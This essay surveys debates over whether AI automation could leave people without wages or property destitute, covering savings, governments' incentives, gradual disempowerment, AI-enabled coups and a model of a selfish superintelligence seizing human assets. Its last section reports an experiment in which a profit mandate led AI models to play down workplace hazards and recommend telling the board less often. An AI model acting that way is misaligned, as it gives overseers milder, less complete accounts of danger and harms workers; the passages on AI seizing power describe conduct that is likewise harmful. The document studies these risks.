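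The distribution of shares allows a rough estimate for the people in between. If all income went to owners in proportion to their present shareholdings, the poorer half of Americans would receive 1 per cent of it. With income per person at $80,000, they would get an average of $1,600 a year each, one-fiftieth of the overall average. That would rise to $16,000 once the economy had grown tenfold, which takes about 13 years at 20 per cent a year. These figures are averages, and the many people in this half who own no shares would receive nothing.

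The blogger Scott Alexander is more optimistic in *Open Thread 415* (2026). He calculates that if the economy grows a hundredfold, anyone with $25,000 in the stock market will have $2.5 million. This holds only if the stock market keeps pace with the economy and the owner can leave the money invested. At 20 per cent growth a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 25 years. A person who lost her job and drew $16,000 a year from her $25,000 would run out of money in the second year. Alexander accepts that people in the first industries to be automated, possibly a great many, may have a very bad time, and that it may outlast their savings. He recommends having enough money to get through it.

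Trammell thinks savers would go hungry only within a narrow range of machine productivity. Machines would have to be productive enough to replace most workers but not productive enough to raise returns sharply or make goods much cheaper. "Even without redistribution, a little bit of savings will save a lot of people," he told Patel. If machines cut the cost of living to a tenth, the person who needed $80,000 at a 20 per cent return would need only $8,000. The argument is strong for people who own a little, at least if land and housing get cheaper along with everything else. It doesn't apply to the quarter of Americans who have no wealth, some of whom would still owe debts they had planned to repay from wages. If wages hold up, as Restrepo expects, these people will merely fall behind, but if wages collapse, they will need gifts or public support to stay alive.

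The number of people with nothing could also grow. Young people now start with little and build up capital by saving part of their wages. Without wages, children would own only what others gave them, and since people are living longer, many would wait a long time to inherit. Adults could lose what they had through fraud, illness or a bad investment. Trammell and Patel mention that, without other redistribution, governments might have to limit how fast people spend, so that nobody uses up the assets they and their heirs would have to live on forever.

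### Houses

Real estate, usually a home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house an almost uniquely ill-suited asset for an automated economy. It does not help produce robots, computers or energy, and the very rich would not compete to buy it as they might a beautiful beach. It also usually comes with little valuable land. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the price of a house reflects either the building, which wears out, or its closeness to other people, which Trammell and Patel expect to matter less.

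This makes a house a poor way to keep up with the rich, but it may still help protect its owner from destitution. A widow who owns her home outright has shelter even if nobody would pay anything for it. She needs money only for food, heating, repairs and property tax, which may come to much less than $16,000. Her neighbour with a large mortgage is worse off, because he needs an income to keep his house. If land becomes scarce, as Barnett expects in the long run, both could gain as their plots rise in value, while tenants would face higher rents.

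### Countries that own few machines

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers whose labour was poorly used, and could make those workers more productive by importing equipment and know-how. When machines no longer need workers, a large workforce no longer attracts investors. Trammell and Patel write that, to a first approximation, countries' relative incomes will then stay proportional to the capital they started with. A country with a tenth as much capital per person as another would continue to have about a tenth of the other's income per person.

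Natural resources could help a few countries, as oil has helped the Gulf states to attract data centres. But resources earn only about 5 per cent of global income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Five per cent is a small share for all the world's poorest countries to divide, but in an economy a hundred times the size of today's it would be worth five times as much as everything the world now produces. Here too, a country could fall hopelessly behind without anyone starving, provided that its people owned the resources and shared the income.

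Countries with neither capital nor resources would be in the same position as a person with no savings. Imas told Patel that rich countries might automate production of the goods they now import, and poor countries would then lose their customers as well. He also described a better possibility, in which poor countries skip a stage of development, as Nigerians did when they adopted mobile banking more widely than Germans. Trammell advises such countries to start buying a broad range of shares in the world economy now, through a national fund or by subsidising their citizens' purchases. He would still train people to use AI, but would put the shares first because AI could arrive quickly.

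### Whether owners would keep their property

All these calculations assume that today's owners of capital, or their heirs, will keep it. The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds this implausible in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026). He argues that it would be odd for AI to become so capable and yet remain under human control and under property law as understood in 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of AI. If the result was abundance instead, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably.

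Thompson also asks why it would matter who owns the robots if robots can supply everyone with everything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responds to a similar hope in *Dos Capital* (2026), his reply to Trammell and Patel. Prices fall and quality rises, he writes, "and then anyone without enough capital starves anyway". A robot bakery could make bread for a whole city, but its owner decides who gets the bread, and someone with no money has nothing to trade for it. Mowshowitz adds that feeding everyone would cost a tiny fraction of total wealth, so a very small tax would be enough if people could still impose one.

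Thompson also replies that people will go on paying one another. He expects courtship to support an economy of its own, since nobody will impress a partner with goods that any robot can produce, and he hopes for a revival of the craftsmanship that built the cathedrals. He argues that if Trammell and Patel assume envy will survive in a world of plenty, they should also assume that people will still value other people's work. But Trammell and Patel allow, in a note added in January 2026, that people may still work under full automation and may earn a great deal, so his objection is fair only against those who think all jobs will vanish. The cathedrals are also less reassuring than Thompson intends, because he attributes them to cheap labour, which meant low pay for the masons.

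Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but lists several they leave unstated. People must be able to survive, remain the main owners of capital, and invest sensibly even though machines far outthink them. Everyone must also respect private property, even when one person owns a galaxy. He particularly doubts that people would remain the main owners, because the highest returns would go to AI systems that somebody had instructed to seek them. If the law allowed those systems to own property, they would end up with nearly all of it. If it did not, he thinks the systems would have trouble trading, and the system of property might stop working.

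In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit extends the criticism to most economic writing on the subject. Kulveit thinks the mathematics is usually right and the mistakes lie in what economists leave out when they reduce the world to a few numbers and equations. For instance, property is often just an entry in a database run by a state or a company, and it has value because the state is willing to enforce it. An economist who assumes secure property therefore also assumes something about who governs.

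Models also assume that people can own capital but not labour. Kulveit points out that AI systems may fit neither category, since their owners can copy them like machines but they can act and learn like workers. If AI systems had their own goals and money to spend on those goals, they would also be consumers, and part of the economy would then serve no human being. The ability to copy them also affects the argument from comparative advantage, which depends on a machine having to give up one task to do another. If its owner can start a second copy instead, the extra task costs no more than running that copy.

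Kulveit compares people surrounded by far more capable AI systems to five-year-olds among adults. Parents can often change what a child wants, and a malicious adult could easily cheat a child. Shareholders in that position might legally sign away their savings. In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, he predicts that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero, because new kinds of capital will appear quickly and AI systems will understand them better than human investors.

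He illustrates the problem by calculating that if an analysis relies on ten assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, all ten hold in only 0.6 per cent of cases. The calculation wrongly treats the assumptions as independent, since people are more likely to keep their shares in a country whose courts still work. More important, 0.6 per cent is the chance that the whole analysis holds, not the chance that people without property will be poor, which could happen under many different institutions. The objections of Mowshowitz and Kulveit weaken the forecast that today's investors will own the future economy, but not premise 3. If AI systems came to own nearly everything, most people who now have comfortable savings would also have too little to live on. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026) applies this reasoning to billionaires, and Simon Lermen's essay *On Owning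 Galaxies* rejects the idea that shares in OpenAI will one day buy moons and galaxies.

### Getting rich before it is too late

Some people in the AI industry have nevertheless concluded that they must get rich now. *Against the Permanent Underclass* describes acquaintances who feel they have to "get the bag" in the last few years that their work can earn an income. Alexander mocks this attitude in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He writes that the fear spreads among well-off people in Silicon Valley rather than among the poor. He thinks the futures in which a few oligarchs own everything occupy only a small range between extinction and plenty for all. Even then, he writes, the worst outcome would be to own a moon in one of the galaxies belonging to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because Amodei has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth.

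The joke depends on a gift, and the recipients would have no claim to it if the giver changed his mind. In *Open Thread 415*, Alexander argues more seriously that nobody needs to join an AI company to share in its success. Its employees have its stock, but anyone with savings can buy stock in Google, or in Amazon and Microsoft, which own parts of other AI companies. This answers the engineer who worries about having $500,000 instead of $50 million, but it doesn't help a cleaner with no savings.

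Alexander had earlier questioned whether class positions would last, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025). He gives eight reasons, among them that AI might kill everyone or make property meaningless, and that voters might turn against idle plutocrats who never die. Inheritance could also split fortunes, since a tycoon with four children leaves each a quarter, though Alexander admits that some of the rich would keep theirs whole. He also imagines a year in which investments grow a thousandfold and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. A person who invested half of it would have $25 million a year later. The widest gap might then be between people who had been investing for centuries and people born recently. He adds that there may be little left worth buying, or that people may move into virtual worlds where they can be as rich as they like. Several of these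 scenarios already include a basic income, so they are much more relevant to whether the poor would stay at the bottom than to whether they would be destitute.

A more recent dispute concerns an imagined future in which everyone receives a claim to part of space and some people sell theirs. The sellers' descendants become a permanent underclass, although a rich one by the standards of 2026. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) objects that whoever designs such claims can choose whether to make them tradable. That choice would also matter for destitution, because someone with an income she can't sell can't lose it in one bad deal, though she also can't use it to raise a large sum in an emergency.

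The essay that prompted Alexander's eight reasons, L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), later part of *The intelligence curse*, was mainly about power. L argues that money is surprisingly bad at buying results today because talent is hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and gave it far more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has been far more successful. Rich people often cannot recognise talent in a field they don't know. Talented people are also rare, and many care more about their own projects than about a higher salary.

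AI would remove these obstacles. Once one AI system could do brilliant research, anyone who could pay for the computing could run a copy and have it work on whatever they chose. An investment fund that now has to find gifted founders could start hundreds of companies staffed entirely by AI. Money would buy more than ever, and people without it would lose the usual ways of challenging those at the top. The Wright brothers used the proceeds of a bicycle shop to beat a well-funded rival, but inventors like them would face competitors who could pay for thousands of better AI engineers.

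L Rudolf L does not think the main danger is material want. He calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, giving 1 per cent of it to foreigners would amount to $500,000 for every person on Earth, enough to yield $25,000 a year at a 5 per cent return. Those doublings would take only a few years if the economy doubled every few months, but 64 years if it doubled every four years. He accepts that people could also lack material comfort if growth were slower or if the transition stripped much of the world's population of its power.

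## Arguments over whether governments would still provide

A person with no wages and no property would need support from somebody else, most likely a government. Governments in rich countries already pay large sums to people who do not work. Premise 5 is that governments would not replace the lost wages once hardly anyone could earn a living. No government has ever run a country where work was worthless, so the dispute is about why owners and rulers have shared wealth in the past.

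### Why owners shared

*The benevolence of the butcher* takes its title from Adam Smith, who wrote that people get their dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. The essay also uses self-interest to explain the rise in living standards since the Industrial Revolution. A machine could multiply a worker's output by a thousand, but it produced nothing without a worker, so its owner still needed one. Owners also needed customers with money and, as work grew more complicated, employees who could read. They therefore benefited from an educated and fairly well-paid population, although workers had to fight for their share of the gains.

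AI that replaced workers would end this need. The essay describes a case in which about 10,000 people own all the AI systems and robots. They could trade what their machines produce with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. If one owner has food, another has energy and a third builds houses, none of them needs a buyer from outside the group. The common objection that companies would go bankrupt without customers is therefore only partly right. Drago and Laine point out that landlords and energy companies could make more money than ever while a chain of cafés became irrelevant.

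The people left out would also lose their usual means of forcing owners to share, because a strike costs an employer only what it costs to do without the strikers. Dockworkers can demand a lot if closing a port costs its owner $5 million a day, but if robots can take over for $50,000 a day, the strikers can't win more than that, however valuable the cargo. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, describes two American unions that won limits on automation while employers still needed their members. Screenwriters won protection against the use of AI in scriptwriting after striking for nearly five months in 2023. Striking dockworkers later failed to get a total ban on automated cranes, gates and lorries, but got protection against fully automated equipment. It is less clear that such agreements would last once the ports could run without dockworkers.

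Revolts succeed partly because soldiers and police sometimes refuse to fire on their neighbours. Even a dictator has to keep enough of them loyal, and so cannot treat their families too badly. Robots would not refuse such orders, so the essay concludes that support for everyone else would depend on the owners' goodwill. It holds that this would be true even under the plan of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to pay people an income from a tax on capital.

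### Christiano's reply

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments under the essay. He accepted that human work would eventually have almost no economic value, but denied that people would then depend on the owners' goodwill. He argued that states collect taxes by threatening force, so companies have to pay whether they want to or not, and that a state that owned AI systems itself would not need that threat.

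Christiano argued that people in a democracy choose who runs the state and keep their votes if they lose their jobs, so they would not simply depend on the state's goodwill.

Owners also depend on the state. Christiano reckons that 99.9 per cent of what capitalists have is legal title and the expectation that the police and courts will enforce it. If law and order broke down, somebody would probably take their property.

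Obedient AI might even make formal rules easier to enforce. At present, an order from a government or a company's owners passes through many people, who may ignore, delay or bend it. If machines carried out the order instead, those with formal control would have actual control. This would benefit both owners and governments, which formally command the army and have the power to tax. Christiano saw no reason to think that owners would benefit more.

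Companies might try to build their own armies. Christiano compared this with today's defence contractors, which could in theory arm a private force and overthrow the American government but have no practical chance of doing so. If Elon Musk began building thousands of automated tanks for his own purposes, the federal government would step in.

Christiano did not think the adjustment would be easy. He called current capital gains taxes inefficient and unlikely to raise much money, and warned that median incomes could fall far below the average if governments did not fix them. The possibility of a revolt or coup also restrains governments now, and without it they would need stronger formal checks.

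### Whether institutions outlast the need for them

The essayist replied that it matters little whether companies or the state end up with more power. If the head of state commanded a robot army, the state would join the owners as one of the powerful parties, and most people would still have no power. The powerful would then see a basic income as a waste. Suppose a company makes a product, A. It pays tax, the state gives the money to the public, and the public spends it on A. The company gets its own money back but has less of A, all of which it could have traded for other companies' products instead. Each company would therefore press for lower taxes, and politicians who needed A to run the state's own AI systems would listen, without anyone having to break the law.

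Christiano thought this kind of reasoning also implied that workers should have taken over long ago, since they physically run the factories while owners have only a piece of paper. They have not, so a group's power can evidently stay far out of proportion to its physical importance. He also doubted that American democracy survives mainly because labour gets 60 per cent of national income instead of nothing.

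The essayist answered that workers leave owners alone because revolution is dangerous. Many people have to coordinate, failure may mean death, and success may bring a dictatorship, so few people with reasonably secure lives would risk it. Owners of obedient machines would face much less risk, because the robots would do the fighting and never change sides.

This answer partly supports Christiano. If property survives now because people fear the alternative, elected government might survive for the same reason. An owner who helped to overthrow the state would also destroy the courts that protect her from the other 9,999 owners, so she would feel safe only if she expected to be on the winning side. The essayist's forecast therefore requires AI to make it easy and safe for owners to move against the voters, which depends on who controls the armed machines and whether the owners act together.

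The essayist and Christiano never settled whether governments would still provide for the public once nobody needed it. The essayist thought institutions might survive for a time "out of inertia" but would eventually give way, as feudalism did after firearms and industry. Christiano expected democracies to be more stable than past monarchies, even if work had no value, because they have fewer plausible challengers and a better way to settle who rules next. He said the claim that people would be trapped with no way out needed a more sophisticated political analysis.

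### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after people for two reasons. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they influence who stays in power through votes or the threat of revolt. A government that relies on income tax gains from good schools because educated people earn more. Once AI brings in the revenue instead, spending on power stations earns the government more money, but spending on schools no longer does. They call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that economists have described in countries rich in oil or minerals.

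The curse would affect even jobs that customers want people to do. Parents may always prefer human teachers, but a state that gains nothing from educated citizens has no financial reason to pay for schools. Rivalry between countries would also discourage governments from providing, because a country that taxed its AI companies to support its people might fall behind one that let them reinvest the money. Drago and Laine draw here on *Anarchy as Architect*, by McInnes and colleagues, which models a world where only societies strong enough to compete survive. In that model, a new technology can lower welfare if it strengthens harsh societies more than pleasant ones. For example, bronze weapons were scarce and so favoured a small warrior elite, while iron later armed whole infantries and spread power more widely.

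Drago and Laine predict that governments will come to rely on taxes from AI companies and then cut spending on people. Governments are still far from relying on such taxes. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, and Dorrell reports that taxes on employment made up just over 67 per cent of American government revenue in 2024 and 46 per cent of British. Drago and Laine suggest that revenue more like a resource-rich state's will be a sign that this is happening. But it would be a poor guide to how people live. Oil provides about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue and mining about a third of the Congolese state's, yet Norway is one of the richest countries in the world and nearly three-quarters of Congolese live on less than $2.15 a day.

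A better test is whether spending on people falls after the revenue has shifted. If countries had automated most work and still supported their citizens well for decades, the incentive might be real but too weak to matter. Pensioners offer a partial test. Most of them will never work again, so the state earns little by looking after them, but democracies spend heavily on them anyway. Pensioners vote, their children would otherwise have to support them, and younger workers expect to need a pension themselves. But the money comes largely from people who still earn wages, and full automation would leave few of them.

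Fear of revolt has persuaded some oil-rich monarchs to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would work again, since a ruler could withdraw the support once the threat had passed, and AI surveillance and cheap drones might prevent any threat from arising. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to break the "intelligence curse". This brings them closer to Christiano than their language suggests, because both rely on votes to protect people whose work has lost its value.

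One reader's comment on *the intelligence curse an essay series* argues that AI able to run an entire economy would already be dangerously capable, and that people would lose control of it before they had to worry about their jobs. If so, the incentives of human rulers would hardly matter.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers how everybody, rulers included, might lose control without any AI system planning to take it. It examines the economy, culture and the state. People steer all three deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and also influence them simply by being necessary to them. Consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of American GDP and pay for work about 60 per cent, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. According to the paper, it is easy to overlook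 how much this matters because nobody has seen a society without it.

Companies that let fast AI systems make decisions would outcompete companies that waited for human approval. People might grow richer for a while even as they lost influence, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, they could no longer meet their basic needs. This could happen if AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or if suppliers stopped making things that only people use.

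So far, beliefs that ruined the people who held them have tended to die out with those people. If AI systems could write, spread and act on an ideology, it could survive however much it harmed people. The state would also need citizens less as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI systems might draft and interpret laws so complex that citizens could not use them without help from AI.

The paper's most useful argument is about how relying on a healthy part of society to correct a failing one could go wrong. If people lose their wages and vote for a generous basic income, their immediate problem is solved. But they now rely on the state's payments while the state no longer relies on their taxes, which shifts economic power from them to the state. Companies can also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

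Kulveit and colleagues therefore predict that human influence will shrink in all three areas, with losses in each making the others worse. They propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the proportion of popular content that people create. Optimists also expect AI's share of GDP to rise, so a rise would not favour this forecast over a hopeful one. It would be strong evidence against the forecast if, in a country where AI did most of the work and ran most companies, voters could still replace the government and the government could still restrain the companies.

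In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) argues that some people would remain in control. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to capital, which people own. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50 per cent. Power might well end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials, but Davidson sees little reason why they would then lose it. A small group could coordinate more easily, and if researchers had solved alignment, truthful AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that everyone losing control despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

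Kulveit replied that an AI system in a government department would serve the department rather than the person nominally in charge of it. The British tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he no longer has any real say over how much it takes or where the money goes. Another commenter objected that kings did not give up power quietly, since Charles I and Louis XVI were executed while fighting to keep it.

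The outcome Davidson expects could be nearly as bad for someone without savings as the one he rejects. She would depend on a few powerful people, though they might choose to be generous. She would also have less to fall back on than a worker has now. One defender of the paper observed that a person who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

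Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in these scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects serious conflict much earlier, because people respond to what they think is coming, as depositors do when a rumour starts a bank run. The strikes by screenwriters and dockworkers, and US Senator Josh Hawley's call to ban self-driving cars and trucks, are early signs of this. Opposition could slow automation or win people lasting support while they still have bargaining power, but it could also end badly. Dorrell points out that German unemployment was just over 30 per cent in 1933, the year Hitler took power. Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that society would decline quietly, but much less reason to expect ordinary people to win the conflict.

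### A selfish ruler's reasons for restraint

A ruler who felt no kindness and feared no voters might still want to keep people productive. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) models a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person at nearly every task. This AI places no value on human welfare but seeks zinc, which people produce. The model builds on Mancur Olson's work on human autocrats, so the same reasoning applies to a dictator with a robot army.

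If the AI seizes everything, it gets S this year. People then have little reason to go on producing, so it gets only s in each later year. If it takes a moderate tax instead, it gets T every year, where S is greater than T and T is greater than s. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places today on a unit of zinc next year. Taxing is at least as good as seizing when

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

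which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Suppose an AI could strip people of everything, which would get it 100 units of zinc this year and 10 in each later year, or tax them and get 40 every year. It will tax them as long as it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since it has no natural lifespan.

Two other versions of the model rely on the same desire for future zinc. In one, people can flee from a greedy superintelligence to a less greedy rival and take some of their productive capacity with them. In the other, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so people go on a kind of strike, producing just enough for themselves until it pays in advance for more.

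All three protections fail if machines can do the work. Suppose the AI could seize the people's land and mines and use robots to get R a year from them. R then replaces s in the formula. If R is 50, the threshold becomes 60/50, or 1.2. Since δ is always below 1, the AI would not choose to tax people instead, however patient it was. It does better by seizing everything whenever robots would yield at least as much as the tax.

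In a footnote, Thompson argues from comparative advantage that a superintelligence might leave zinc mining to people, even if it could do the job better, so that it could work on interstellar engineering. But the mining could still be worth less than a person's food, and the AI could run a second copy of itself to do it. Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them in other ways, such as by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, though they would need to have something it wanted.

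One protection in the model does not depend on people doing useful work. If a government can punish theft and is better off punishing it than tolerating it, a selfish AI will trade, because stealing and being punished would leave it worse off. This is essentially Christiano's argument about taxes. It requires the public to keep control of a government that is stronger than the owners and their machines, and for people in many countries it requires something more.

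### Seizing power with automated forces

A coup normally needs many people, any of whom may refuse to take part or tell the authorities. With an automated army, a handful of people with the right access might be enough. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on policy for robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, warns that the spread of robots could rapidly concentrate corporate power and might even make a coup easier. A commenter under *The benevolence of the butcher* was more worried about generals and heads of state. In the commenter's scenario, the American army automates to keep up with its rivals. A president appoints political allies to national security posts, loses an election, and launches a coup after alleging fraud. Much of the command structure is automated by then, so a few loyalists can hold the important places.

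Christiano agreed that aligned AI would make it easier to build an army that answers to one person, but added that it would also make it easier to build one that obeys the law. He said governments have the right and the motive to stop rich people from raising armies. But armies would find AI much harder to check than ordinary weapons. Engineers can test whether a tank's gun fires more easily than whether ten thousand drones would refuse an illegal order. The essay suggests giving every citizen a piece of the cryptographic key needed to command the AI. The essayist wanted this to give large groups real power without letting any individual paralyse the country, but did not know how to achieve both.

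A coup would not necessarily make people destitute, because feeding everyone would cost a rich dictator very little. But nobody could force the dictator to do it, or to continue.

### Owners capturing the law

Owners might also get their way legally. When jobs disappear, governments lose revenue just as more people need help. They then have to tax capital, which can move abroad. The shift would have to be large, because American taxes add about 25 per cent to the cost of employing people but only 5 per cent to the cost of capital such as software and equipment, according to an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that Dorrell cites. A government that depended on a few AI companies for most of its revenue would have good reason to listen to them. Support for the unemployed could shrink a little every year even while elections continued as before.

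*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents operate through companies that can be held legally liable. It responds to the charge that these companies would form an oligarchy by arguing that the profits of automation will go somewhere in any case, that governments can tax the companies' assets, and that people will still have the vote. For other ways in which people might lose power, it says the remedies "will be political". This shows that governments would have the means to support people, but not that politics would keep working in people's favour, which is what the essayist and Christiano disagreed about.

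*Position* (2026) proposes taxing tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early might help, since people bargain best while others still need them. But later governments could repeal the tax, and would want to if the incentive disappears as completely as the paper expects. The tax would be safer if a constitution protected it, or if it paid for shares that people already held and would fight to keep. Even then, the essayist's objection to Altman's fund would apply, because shares guarantee nothing if a few people control the AI itself.

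*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys policies for every stage from modest automation to an economy where AI does all essential production, research and decision-making. At that last stage, changing policy would require the cooperation of whoever controlled the AI systems, so the early choices matter most. State ownership of AI, which Christiano suggested, would remove the companies' leverage over the government but increase the government's leverage over everyone else.

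### People in countries without AI companies

Votes and taxes offer much less protection to people who live outside the countries where AI companies operate. A Kenyan cannot vote in American elections, and Kenya cannot easily tax a data centre in Texas. *The benevolence of the butcher* noted this problem with Altman's fund, which would pay only Americans, even if American companies had taken over work from people in other countries.

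Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, argue that the harm could begin long before full automation. If AI systems decided who gets loans, insurance and contracts using records they can check, a street trader who deals in cash would have too few records to get a loan. Without one, she could not build up the records that would help her next time. She would fall further behind although her work is as useful as before.

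Full automation might leave people in poor countries with no role in the world economy, which Lechuga López and Lara describe as a shift from exploitation to irrelevance. Colonial powers were brutal, but they needed the people they ruled to work. Lechuga López and Lara fear that an automated economy would need only poor countries' land and natural resources, and could extract them with hardly any local workers.

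Lechuga López and Lara also describe a much better future, in which expert medical advice, teaching and economic planning become cheap everywhere and birthplace no longer matters. But they accept that extra intelligence achieves less where infrastructure and institutions are lacking. Free medical advice does not supply a clinic with electricity or medicine. They think the most likely future is an intensified version of the present, in which rich people in poor countries do well out of AI while informal workers become ever more cut off from credit, insurance and public services.

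People who are cut off would not necessarily be destitute. A family that farms its own land could still feed itself, and might get better harvests with an AI system's advice. A clerk in a large city who loses her job has no land to farm, and the family would have none either if a mining company or its own government took it. Income from minerals could support the clerk and the family, but only if officials did not keep it. Otherwise they would need help from foreign governments, which they cannot vote out.

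## Experiments on AI systems told to maximise profit

Premise 4 is that companies will tell their AI systems to maximise profit, which leaves the systems no reason to support people who have neither wages nor property. It follows from the instruction alone that such a system won't feed people who can't pay, unless feeding them makes money some other way. A stronger claim is that the system will also harm customers, suppliers and other outsiders when that is profitable. Researchers have tested this stronger claim on a small scale by giving AI systems an invented company to work for and recording what they do.

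### Whether companies need the public as customers

Companies as a whole could still make a profit if most people had no money, which answers the objection that they would have to keep the public in funds. Every dollar that companies earn becomes somebody's income, and if workers don't get it, owners do. Suppose a country produces $100 billion of goods a year, with $60 billion going to workers and $40 billion to owners. If machines replace the workers and owners receive the full $100 billion, they can buy everything the country produces. Owners will want different things, such as data centres instead of cheap groceries, so supermarkets that relied on workers' wages will close while firms that build data centres expand. Companies can also sell to each other, as the 10,000 owners in *The benevolence of the butcher* would.

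If owners tried to hoard their income instead of spending or investing it, total sales would fall, causing a recession. Governments and central banks normally fight recessions by spending more or cutting interest rates. The extra government spending could go to the public as payments, but it could also go to other things, such as warships.

A single company would also lose money by supporting its own customers. Suppose a supermarket gives a former cashier $20,000 a year and she spends $5,000 of it there. If the supermarket makes a profit of 4 cents on each dollar of sales, it gets back $200.

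### What company law requires

Company law does not strictly oblige companies to maximise profit, though some people think it does. In 1919 the Supreme Court of Michigan told Henry Ford that a business exists mainly for its shareholders' profit, and ordered the Ford company to pay them a large dividend. But it let Ford go ahead with a factory expansion that the same shareholders opposed, reasoning that judges are not business experts. American courts still rarely overrule directors who act in good faith, with reasonable information and no conflict of interest. Directors can give to charity or pay generous wages if they think it will help the business in the long run. In 2014 the US Supreme Court wrote, in a case about the craft shop chain Hobby Lobby, that corporate law does not require companies to put profit above everything else. British directors must promote the company's success for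 its shareholders' benefit, while having regard to employees, the community and the environment.

The law limits how far directors can put other aims ahead of shareholders' financial interests. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the directors of the classified advertising website Craigslist, who had openly put serving the community ahead of the financial interests of a minority shareholder, eBay. Directors who are selling control of a company generally have to seek the best price for it.

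A company can loosen these limits by becoming a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic and OpenAI's main business have done. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose named in its charter. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so losing a job to the company's AI would not give someone the right to sue.

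The law therefore allows companies to tell their AI to be generous but rarely requires it. It also forbids directors from knowingly breaking other laws for profit. The pressure to maximise profit comes mostly from investors, managers' bonuses and competitors, so instructions to maximise profit are likely to be common but not universal.

### Changing one paragraph

In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) measured the effect of a profit mandate by adding one paragraph to an AI model's instructions. Eight models, each from a different developer, worked as financial assistants to a fictional maker of cleaning products. In each trial, a model read one internal report that contained a possible warning sign, then judged how serious it was and whether the board needed to know.

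One report showed workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters. Another showed that near-accidents were several times as frequent on one shift as on the others. The third concerned a bathroom cleaner whose test results for eye irritation fell on the line between two hazard categories. In every report, one of the company's experts offered a reassuring explanation. The manager in the second, for example, thought workers on that shift were simply better at reporting problems.

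The models' instructions came in three versions. The first did not state the company's aims. In the second, the models' "primary objective" was to maximise profitability, and they were to neither escalate routine matters nor miss serious ones. The third added that escalation disrupts operations and that missed hazards cost money. Each of the eight models dealt with each report 50 times under each version, for a total of 3,600 trials. A panel of three AI models, one of which was also among the eight under test, graded the answers by majority vote.

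The profit mandate raised the proportion of answers that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and cut the proportion that recommended telling the board from 74.4 to 60.5 per cent. In a company where AI systems read 10,000 reports like these a year, about 1,400 fewer would reach the board. The version that spelled out the costs on both sides had similar effects, though it reduced recommendations to tell the board by less.

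The models acknowledged the danger in over 99 per cent of their written reasoning, with or without the mandate, but the mandate changed how they used financial arguments. Without it, 56 per cent of the reasoning cited money as a reason to escalate, for instance because a lawsuit would cost more than an inspection. With it, that share fell to 46 per cent, while the share citing money as a reason to dismiss the risk rose from 24 to 36 per cent. With the mandate, the models also rated identical facts as less severe. A director who read such a report would therefore get a milder account of the danger, with no sign that the profit goal had influenced it.

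The mandate's effect varied enormously between models. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed risks 20.7 points more often under the mandate, while Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed. With only eight models, the average depends heavily on which ones were tested. Under the strictest of So's five statistical checks, there is a 6 per cent chance of seeing an effect this large if the mandate did nothing. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini dropped from about 20 points to 3 when the model spent more effort on reasoning. All eight are older models, and several were small and cheap even when new.

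In a further test on four of the models, So tried other goals and left out the warning against needless escalation. A bare profit goal raised risk-dismissing answers by 8.3 points. Maximising growth and maximising efficiency each raised them by 9.7 points, and even "sound business judgment" raised them by 7.2. A goal of safety alone had no effect. A goal of profit and safety together still raised them by 6.4 points, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A company may therefore not be able to cancel the effect of a profit goal just by adding the word "safety".

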